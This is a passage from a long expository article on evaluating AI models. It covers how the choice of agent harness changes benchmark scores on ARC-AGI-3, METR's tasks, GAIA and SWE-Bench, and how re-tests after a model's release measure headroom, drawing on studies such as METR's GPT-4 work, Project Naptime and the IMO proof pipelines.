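The gap between the models in the Provider Adapter could be larger or smaller than 54.9 points. Measuring it would require Sol's score in that harness on the semi-private games. The nearest figure is OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games, which can't be safely converted to a semi-private score. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, yet Sol scored higher on them than on the official test.

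Setting Fable 5.2's 81.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would repeat the error. In the Standard harness, Fable leads by 11 points.

### One interface for all, or the conditions of real use

ARC Prize designed the benchmark to measure the intelligence of a model, not of the engineers who build a harness for a particular test. The Decoder reports that, in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A shared minimal interface rules out this kind of help and lets readers compare companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill a person can, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

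OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products run them the same way. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures a configuration that few customers would use.

The Duke example is good evidence against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but little evidence against retained reasoning, which contains no such strategies. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could be unfair, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

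ARC Prize's own policy strengthens OpenAI's case. The policy aims to give people and AI systems the same test, and the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. But they had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's runs in a third harness, PRO-LONG, as the combined performance of a model and its tools. Astra could run code there, and for one maze game it wrote a path-finder, a combat solver and a program to predict the guards' patrols.

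A shared interface may suit one company's models better than another's, so it doesn't guarantee matched effort, just as a shared weight decay didn't make the comparison between Lion and AdamW fair. But adapters also make effort unequal, because each company builds its own and has an interest in a high score. The 2.5-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could come from the models or from the adapters.

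The Standard score remains useful for the narrower question of how well a model copes when it has to write down everything it will need later. That matters to someone who passes work between separate sessions. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and explains the two labels in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Other teams have also achieved high scores by preserving what the model learns. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor. Frieder also compressed and retrained the model, and concludes that no single component explains the result.

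Strands Agents reports that its open-source harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Outsiders can't run the semi-private games, so the higher score probably comes from the public ones, which anyone can practise on.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Frieder's system ran on Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming. In February 2026, METR published a test that found no general gain in scores from using Codex or its Anthropic counterpart, Claude Code, even though both have had far more engineering work than a typical test harness.

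A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR mostly uses two harnesses to measure it, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe does more at each step. One copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5.

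To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about as often as expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, which might have limited the result because the model's capability curve in Claude Code had not clearly flattened by then. Raising the budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

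METR also read transcripts from tasks on which the developers' harnesses had done much worse than its own. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them.

Other failures fit products that people normally use interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the user more help, although METR's tasks have no human in the loop. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found on the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer watching the session could have told it to try again.

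METR concludes from these results only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference. It thinks that small changes, such as a prompt discouraging the model from giving up early, might help moderately. METR's own harnesses may have had a slight advantage, because each model's result came from whichever of the two had worked better for it in preliminary measurements (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5). A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also have done better in that harness, though METR doubts that it would have doubled the time horizon.

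### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for a more general answer in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This public collection of results covers 18 models on benchmarks of programming, web browsing and scientific work, usually with both a general-purpose harness and one made for the benchmark.

The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the harness to these two predictors improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

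The method probably overstates the effect of harnesses relative to that of models, for two reasons. Better models tend to cost more, so accounting for cost first removes part of the models' effect. Most specialised harnesses also appear on a single benchmark, so the calculation can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while it has to give each model one effect across all benchmarks.

The choice of general-purpose harness matters as well. In this one, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. If that suits a task badly, any alternative will look impressive, just as any new method does next to an untuned baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results depend on this choice, and that the specialised harnesses may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work well elsewhere.

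Their findings on cost and ranking don't depend on the regression. In the strongest cases, a specialised harness achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Prices for a given level of performance fall roughly tenfold a year, so this saving equals about two years of price declines.

On GAIA, a test of everyday research questions, the change helped some models and hurt others. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.17, so only about 58% of model pairs kept their order. On SciCode, a programming benchmark, the rankings mostly stayed the same.

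Some models' scores on the leaderboard differed by more than 30 points between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists three models that ran in both SWE-Agent, a harness for software tasks, and the general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general-purpose one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The gap for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points.

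Two other analyses found the opposite, that the model matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effects of both across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three working harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the harness 0.3%. This ninefold difference in variance means that the model's typical effect was about three times as large as the harness's.

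These findings can all be correct, because how much of the variation harnesses or models explain depends on which ones the researchers include. If a study compares three good harnesses, the choice of harness will explain almost none of the variation, but adding one that hides half of the model's work will make it explain a lot. There is therefore no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more, and a percentage from one collection of tests can't be used to correct results from another.

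*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. These estimates are rough, and the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. But Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation on CORE-Bench Hard between results from the benchmark's own harness and results from Claude Code, though the Claude Code results cover only Claude models.

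### Whether stronger models need less help

A better model might work around a poor harness, in which case the problem would fade with time. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) offers some support for this. On a benchmark of software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the second range covers only three harnesses, which don't include the weakest one from the first range. The survey also found that complicated harnesses did no better than simple ones with well-chosen tools.

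Starace (2026) tested the idea in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* by running five models in three harnesses, after publishing a prediction that the strongest models would be least sensitive to the choice of harness. The prediction was wrong. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, the largest gap of any model, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

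The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The harnesses also had different tools. The ReAct version had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven harnesses, suggests that the scoring rule affects whether stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of harness. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when a score of 0.8 was enough to pass a task (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). A 2027 model may therefore still need a suitable harness.

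### Similar pass rates at very different costs

The choice of harness can change how much a run costs even when it barely changes the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose, 50% in OpenCode and 50% in OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%, respectively. With only 50 tasks, most of these differences are too small to distinguish from zero.

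Token use per solved task differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million, a 40-fold range. OpenCode ran for only about 1.2 times as many turns as Goose, so nearly all of the difference between them came from the number of tokens per turn.

The factor of 40 may be too high. At 28,000 tokens per solved task and a 48% success rate, an average Goose run used about 13,500 tokens, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A harness that sends the model its instructions and the earlier conversation on every turn would normally need many more. Goose reports a single total for text read and text written, which may leave out some of the repeated reading. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the possible causes of the ratio, but still consider it robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable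 because both report their tokens in the same way, and their ratio is only 1.4.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a smaller effect that varied by model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

Vats and Golev's failure counts also show that testing models with only one software setup can mislead people about why they fail. Goose runs mostly ended with faulty reasoning. OpenHands runs more often ended with a wrong solution or at the turn limit, and OpenCode runs often ran out of time. The pattern was broadly similar for both models. Someone might conclude that the models reason badly from the Goose results alone, or that they are too slow from the OpenCode results alone.

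### Repairing a broken harness and polishing a working one

Most of this evidence can be explained by whether the harness gives the model what it needs. If something essential is missing, the model can perform very poorly, and adding it then produces a large gain. Once the model can see its earlier work, use suitable tools and submit an answer, further engineering often adds little to the score.

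The explanation is empty if we call a harness broken whenever a different one scores higher. To test it, we need to identify what the weaker harness lacked without looking at the scores:

| Comparison | What the weaker harness lacked | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning from earlier moves | 36 to 80 points |
| Opus 4.7 on GAIA | Possibly a suitable search tool | 14 to 28 points |
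| SWE-Agent against the general-purpose harness | Unknown | 34 to 48 points |
| METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex | Nothing identified | None detectable |
| Vats and Golev's three harnesses | Nothing identified | 0 to 8 points |

ARC-AGI-3 supports the explanation most clearly. OpenAI found the defect by studying the model's attempts, and fixing it raised the score and reduced the repeated thinking. The METR result and the three open-source harnesses also fit the explanation. It is unclear whether the general-purpose harness does, because public data don't isolate which components cause the differences, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* notes.

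The GAIA results are harder to explain. If the ReAct harness simply had worse tools, we would expect every model to score lower with it, but GPT-5.5's score hardly dropped. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a model called Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two, while each of the other models scored about the same in all three. A harness that works well for one model can evidently work badly for another, so testers have to check each combination of model and harness.

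Even a working harness may not bring out everything the model can do. METR compared existing general-purpose products, and a harness built for a particular kind of task might still do much better. But if the transcripts show no sign that the harness is hindering the model, there is little reason to add a large correction for the harness.

### Checking the harness before trusting the score

1. Decide what the score is for. For leaderboards about typical use, Gundlach and colleagues recommend the harness that customers will use. For leaderboards about maximum ability, they recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result.
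2. Read a sample of failed transcripts. Look for work that the model repeats because it can't see the earlier result, correct answers that the scorer rejects, questions to an absent user, and missing or faulty tools. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 runs failed because two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.
3. Try the developer's recommended settings. Allow general features such as retained reasoning, and exclude anything that contains knowledge of the test. This requires reading the harness's files. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one official harness for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loads worked examples that overlap with the test itself.
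4. Run at least two harnesses on the same tasks with the same token budget, and check that neither curve is still rising steeply. If you plan to report only the best of several harnesses, choose it on separate tasks.
5. Publish every result with the name of the harness, its settings and the cost.

In an invented example, a tester runs models A and B on 100 tasks, once in a neutral harness and once with each developer's settings.

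| | Neutral harness | Developer's settings | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 62% | 26 | 4 |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 12 | 7 |

Before the second run, the tester reads A's 60 failures in the neutral harness. In 24 of them, the model repeated work that was no longer in its context, and in six, the harness rejected an answer because of its format. The other 30 look like poor reasoning. If the tester has classified these failures correctly and the new settings fix only the harness, A's score should rise to at most 70%.

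The score rises to 62%. Of the 26 tasks gained, 22 come from the 30 failures that the tester had blamed on the harness, and four come from the other 30 failures. This supports the diagnosis. If the gains had been spread evenly across the two groups, the tester would have had to look for another cause.

Because both runs use the same tasks, the uncertainty depends on how many tasks changed. With g tasks gained, l tasks lost and n tasks in total, the standard error of the change, as a number of tasks, is:

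√(g + l − (g − l)²/n)

For A this is 5.0, so the gain is 22 points, give or take about 10. For B it is 4.3, so a gain of 5 points, give or take about 8, could easily be chance. Small tests make this problem much worse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench by 27 points. The test had 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and noise from single runs was about two tasks.

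The tester should report that B leads by 5 points in the neutral harness and that A leads by 12 with the developers' settings. A's 62% is useful as a lower bound for a claim about the capability frontier. If B's developer offers no way to retain reasoning or compact long records, a third run of both models in an open-source harness with those features would help show whether A's lead comes from the model or its developer's software.

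A tester who can't do two full runs should run the second harness on a random sample of tasks. Rerunning only the tasks that failed with the first harness misses those that passed with it but fail with the second. In the example, that approach would have counted A's 26 gains but not its four losses, giving a score of 66% instead of 62%.

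## Allowing for improvements found after a model's release

Testers can only use the methods that exist on the day of the test. A released model's weights (its learned parameters) can stay the same for years while people keep inventing better prompts, harnesses and training methods for it. The best score anyone could get in March may therefore understate what the same model can do by December. Nobody can measure these gains in advance, so estimates rely on how much older models' scores changed when people re-tested them with newer methods.

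A model can score higher on a re-test because the original test was poor, because the new one uses more computing power, or because someone has found a better method. Testers can make the first two improvements at release, without waiting for new methods. A tester who has already raised the token budget and repaired the harness should therefore expect a smaller gain from later re-tests than one who tried a single prompt.

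### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an attempt to measure headroom in OpenAI's GPT-4. It compared the raw model, straight from its main training run, with the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. The three differ because of OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different raw model.

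METR also built four harnesses of increasing complexity. The first gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python programs. The second used OpenAI's format for calling tools, and the third added web browsing, file editing and aids to structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second copy, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

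The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game or making rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning carried about 61% of the weight. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the success rate had stopped rising.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, simplest harness | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, simplest harness | 30% ± 6 |
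| June 2023 GPT-4, most elaborate harness | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the margin on that gain would be 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16. METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

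METR gave reasons its estimates might be too high. It included some task families only after a related agent succeeded on at least one of their tasks, which favours tasks at a difficulty where agents' scores differ. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so some of the 25 points may reflect a weak starting score.

There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered a limited kind of training, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks may also have resembled ones OpenAI had already optimised for, whereas dangerous skills could be further from OpenAI's training and so have more room to improve.

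The limits on training turned out to matter a lot. From September 2024, developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems appear. On a student contest from February 2025, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%, while the best reasoning models passed 90%. The data can't separate the effect of the new training from that of other changes in the models. But if even a third of the rise came from post-training, post-training added far more than METR could by giving GPT-4 better harnesses.

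### Converting a gain into training compute

An eight-point gain on METR's tasks may represent a very different improvement from an eight-point gain on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

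Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and scores p* with a post-training enhancement. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues based these figures on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own.

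The available data often give only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier (a copy of the model trained to judge solutions) chose one. This system beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26. Each answer also took about 200 times as much compute to produce, which the gain does not count.

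With more data, we can estimate the gain itself. Assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by F adds k points, an enhancement that adds g points has:

compute-equivalent gain = F^(g/k)

In another experiment, a verifier trained on feedback about each step of a solution scored 8 points higher than one trained only on final answers. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. The gain from step-by-step feedback is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

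This result depends heavily on k, which is a property of the benchmark. If 200 times the compute had added 40 points, the same 8-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.9. If it had added only 5 points, the factor would be about 4,800. A very large factor can therefore mean either that the enhancement is excellent or that more training barely helps on that test.

The problem appears in real data on Minerva, a model Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text. By the straight-line method, the fine-tuning had a gain of 5 on GSM8K, the mathematics test described earlier, and 1,700 on MATH, a harder test. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimated gain on MATH rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

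Weak baselines also inflate the estimated gain. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. The estimated gain from prompting the model to reason step by step was about 9 with PaLM but smaller with newer models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that raw models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than smaller ones. Where that happens, C′ may have several values or none. The best scores reached after post-training rise much more steadily with compute.

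Compute-equivalent gain also fails for tasks that a model can't attempt without the enhancement, such as browsing the web. Multiplying the gains of several enhancements is as unreliable as multiplying the losses discussed earlier. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, tried to extend the survey into a trend over time but concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed. Compute-equivalent gain is good for showing that a cheap change can improve a model as much as an expensive training run, but it is too unstable to correct a score on a different test.

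### Project Naptime, with attempts matched

Re-tests of unchanged models give more direct evidence. In the Naptime result mentioned earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one type of software flaw rose from 5% to 100%, which looks like proof of enormous room for improvement. *CyberSecEval 2*, by Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024), reported the original scores and concluded that language models were still far from doing well at such tasks. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, published much higher scores.

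The original test demanded a bare answer with no reasoning. Naptime allowed reasoning, tools and up to 16 steps per attempt, and it checked answers automatically. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt with 1, 10 and 20 attempts, so we can compare the two set-ups with the number of attempts held equal. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores, out of 1:

| Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
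|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, original prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On the buffer-overflow tasks, the gain remains in this comparison. Every success with the original prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected that prompt's score to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts were allowed.

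On the harder memory-corruption tasks, most of the apparent gain disappears. The announcement reported an improvement from 0.24 to 0.76, but the 0.24 was another model's score. GPT-4 Turbo started at 0.16, so it gained 0.60. Of this, 0.16 came from detecting success more reliably, 0.10 from allowing 20 attempts, and the remaining 0.34 from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then discovered that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. The table shows the scores after they removed it. Naptime's advantage was then 0.23 with 20 attempts and only 0.06 with one.

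Little of this gain required new methods. Researchers already knew in April 2024 that models do better when they can reason and use tools, so the Naptime result mostly shows how poor the original test was. Adding a sentence that stated the goal of the buffer-overflow tasks raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts. A weaker model may be unable to use a better harness. With 20 attempts at the same tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime.

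### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

MathArena's original test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took much more work than the one in the previous case. It used the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, right after their release. Each problem is worth 7 points and requires a full proof. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked the winning proof. Over four such runs, Gemini averaged 13.3 of 42 points (31.6%). One grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

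The same month, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported that the same model had solved five of the six problems. In the paper's pipeline, the model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. Given a different prompt, the model then checks every step and lists the errors, and it revises the proof in response. The pipeline accepts a proof only when it passes five checks.

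| | MathArena | Huang and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13.3 of 42 points | Five problems solved, or 35 points at full marks |
| Grading | Two independent people marked each proof without knowing which model wrote it | The model's own checks, with the proofs published for readers to examine |
| Hints | None | One general hint on each of two problems at first, none in later runs |
| Cost | About $108 per run of six problems | No total given; the runs without hints cost more |

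Huang and Yang's hints suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry, which turns a figure into equations, for problem 2. Gemini had scored zero on problem 2 in all four MathArena runs, but with the hint its first attempt was almost correct. When Huang and Yang later removed both hints and changed nothing else, the pipeline still solved the two problems, so the hints saved computation but were not essential.

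Some of the numbers don't quite match, but the discrepancies are small next to the gain. Huang and Yang report about 85.7%, which is 36 points, one more than five perfect proofs would earn. They also extended the pipeline to GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which solved the same five problems. Their baseline for Grok 4 is 21.4%, while MathArena's paper gives 5.0 points, or 11.9%.

The token budget partly explains the gain. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and Huang and Yang observed that it ran out of tokens in almost every proof attempt. Unlike making 32 separate attempts, reviewing and revising gives the model a new budget to continue the same proof.

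A later contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, provides a cleaner comparison. A single group, MathArena, tested Gemini both alone and with the pipeline from Huang and Yang's public code. The code was released before the contest, so nobody could have used the problems to adjust the pipeline. Gemini scored 57.7% alone, which would have ranked 92nd among the 434 human contestants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have ranked third.

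Neither result shows that the pipeline let models solve much harder problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, while problem 6 was exceptionally hard. All three of Huang and Yang's models failed to solve it. Google DeepMind (2025) entered a more advanced Gemini system, Deep Think, which the Olympiad's coordinators gave 35 points. It also failed to solve problem 6.

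### How much headroom is left?

People who expect large gains after a model's release argue that users discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after it came out, and that companies now start on the next model long before they have fully explored the last one. If they are right, re-testing an old model with current methods should raise its score a lot, even when the original testers were competent, and older models should gain more.

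Others think that developers now do most of this work themselves. Reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches a model to plan, use tools and check its answers, so a better harness adds little. If they are right, improvements found after release should bring small gains in areas that developers train for heavily, such as programming, and larger gains where success is hard to score automatically. An old model with every modern aid should also still fall well short of a new one.

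The evidence from programming supports the second view. METR's 2026 comparison, described earlier, found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simpler harnesses, and METR says its previous checks had similar results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding agent for machine-learning engineering brought little benefit and often made results worse. A specialised harness that helped a weak model tended to lose its advantage with a stronger one. The paper's summary is that post-training has taken over the role of the harness.

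*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues the opposite. It claims that much of the recent change in what AI can do in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses this change because METR tests models in its own harness. In a reply to the post, METR said it had tested both products. Both claims can be true, because a harness could help a programmer steer the model without raising scores on METR's tasks, where the model works alone.

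Results on mathematical proofs support the first view, at least for 2025, because even with 32 attempts and a tournament, the score was more than 50 percentage points below what better elicitation achieved. They also fit the idea that more room for improvement remains on tasks that are hard to score. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% on four contests with numerical answers, which a program can check, but got 31.6% on the Olympiad's proofs. A tester could treat the 79.5% as a rough forecast of what better elicitation would achieve on proofs, and Huang and Yang's result was close to it. The agreement is partly luck, since the Olympiad's problems are harder, but the method gives testers a starting point when no re-test exists.

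An older model's headroom may keep growing as its successors get better at building harnesses for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built harnesses for a weaker model, which then took a test about what other people believe. On the platform with the largest difference, harnesses built by stronger models raised the score by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the harness the weaker model built itself. Some of this gain would not carry over to other tests, because the best harnesses turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit rules. METR's ban on task-specific help would exclude such rules.

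When a system combines several models, its score doesn't show what each could do alone. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a third-party harness around ChatGPT that got the best score on a test of research mathematics, six or seven out of ten, with query charges of almost $1,000 in some cases. When ChatGPT got stuck, it could send queries to Claude and Gemini. The result counts towards the capability frontier, but it doesn't measure how much headroom ChatGPT has alone.

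The disagreement also depends on whether later improvements draw out existing skills or create new ones, a distinction that *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes precise. If they mostly make existing skills more reliable, a tester can detect the room for improvement today by giving the model many attempts and looking for rare successes. But this works only if the test set-up makes success possible. Twenty attempts with the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt produced no complete solution to the buffer-overflow tasks, although GPT-4 Turbo could solve all of them with Naptime. Because of the harness defect in ARC-AGI-3, repeating the same test there would also have missed much of what the model could do.

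So a single allowance for all models and tasks would be wrong in almost every case. For a well-trained agent on programming tasks in a working harness, the evidence favours a small allowance for better harnesses. A larger allowance is reasonable for work that developers can't score automatically, or for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can train it further.

### Building a record of past gains

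The best way to estimate an allowance is to re-test similar older models with current methods and see how much they gain. These models form a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one in question.

1. Choose the models and tasks before looking at any new results, and publish every outcome, including gains of zero.
2. Rerun the original test with its original settings. Glazunov and Brand did this and got 0.02 where Bhatt and colleagues had reported 0.05.
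3. Apply current methods with the original token budget and number of attempts, then again with larger ones. The difference shows how much of the gain needs extra computing.
4. Record the model's age, the kind of task, the original effort, both scores and both costs.

Gains in points are hard to compare, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10. A better measure is the share of the missing score that the re-test recovered:

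share recovered = (new score − old score) / (maximum score − old score)

The cases above make a small first record:

| Model and test | Approximate age at re-test | Old score | New score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | 9 months | 30% | 38% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, 20 attempts | 7 months | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption, 20 attempts | 7 months | 32% | 55% | 34% |
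| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Olympiad | 4 months | 32% | 83% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, university contest | 5 months | 58% | 95% | 87% |

All five re-tests happened within a year of the model's release, so we can't tell from them whether gains grow as a model ages. The published results also probably overstate the gains, because researchers have more reason to publish a dramatic improvement than a failed attempt at one. METR's studies are valuable partly because METR published them despite finding so little improvement.

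Suppose a new model scores 40% on a set of software tasks, and a tester has a larger record of eight re-tests of other models on similar tasks, each about a year after release. In those re-tests, the models gained 0%, 4%, 8%, 10%, 16%, 20%, 35% and 60% of the points they had originally missed. The median is 13%, so a reasonable forecast for the new model in a year is 40 + 0.13 × 60, or about 48%. The largest share, 60%, would take it to 76%. If the new model is typical of the group, there is a one in nine chance that it will gain a larger share than any of the eight did.

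The tester should then ask whether the new model is typical of the earlier ones. The forecast is too high if the new model's first test was much more thorough than the earlier models' first tests, and it may be too low if stronger AI systems will help with the re-test. If developers now do more post-training before release than they did a few years ago, the tester should give recent cases more weight than old ones.

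### Contamination and silent updates

A re-test can also show a gain that doesn't come from better elicitation. The problems may have spread online since the original test, and the new method may give the model access to them through web search, newer fine-tuning data or a second model that has seen the answers. Huang and Yang avoided some more powerful versions of their models partly because they couldn't turn off web search in those versions.

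Balunovic and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing models' results on two years of the same contest, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. On AIME, an American high-school contest, most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 results, and one scored nearly 60 points higher. Even new problems can be contaminated. Eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form, though most of these were easy.

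A company can also change a closed model without renaming it. MathArena considers this a minor risk for its own tests because it runs them within hours or days of a contest, but that reason doesn't apply to a re-test a year later. METR's 2024 study used dated versions of GPT-4, which lets others check that they have the same model. Where no dated version exists, rerunning the test with the original settings helps separate the effect of new methods from other changes. Suppose a model scored 30% at release, scores 36% today with the same settings, and reaches 50% with new methods. The new methods account for 14 of the 20 added points, and the other 6 could come from an update to the model, contamination or chance.

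This check can fail if the model has memorised answers that it gives only with a better prompt or more time. A tester can catch this by running both the old and new methods on new tasks of similar difficulty. If the gain is 20 points on the old tasks and 8 on the new ones, the tester should record a gain of 8 points.

All of this requires the model to still be available. Companies withdraw their closed models, so a record covering several years will consist mostly of models with public weights. People can keep training these models indefinitely, so these models may show more headroom than closed models of the same age.

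## Counting the attempts behind a success, a failure or an untried task

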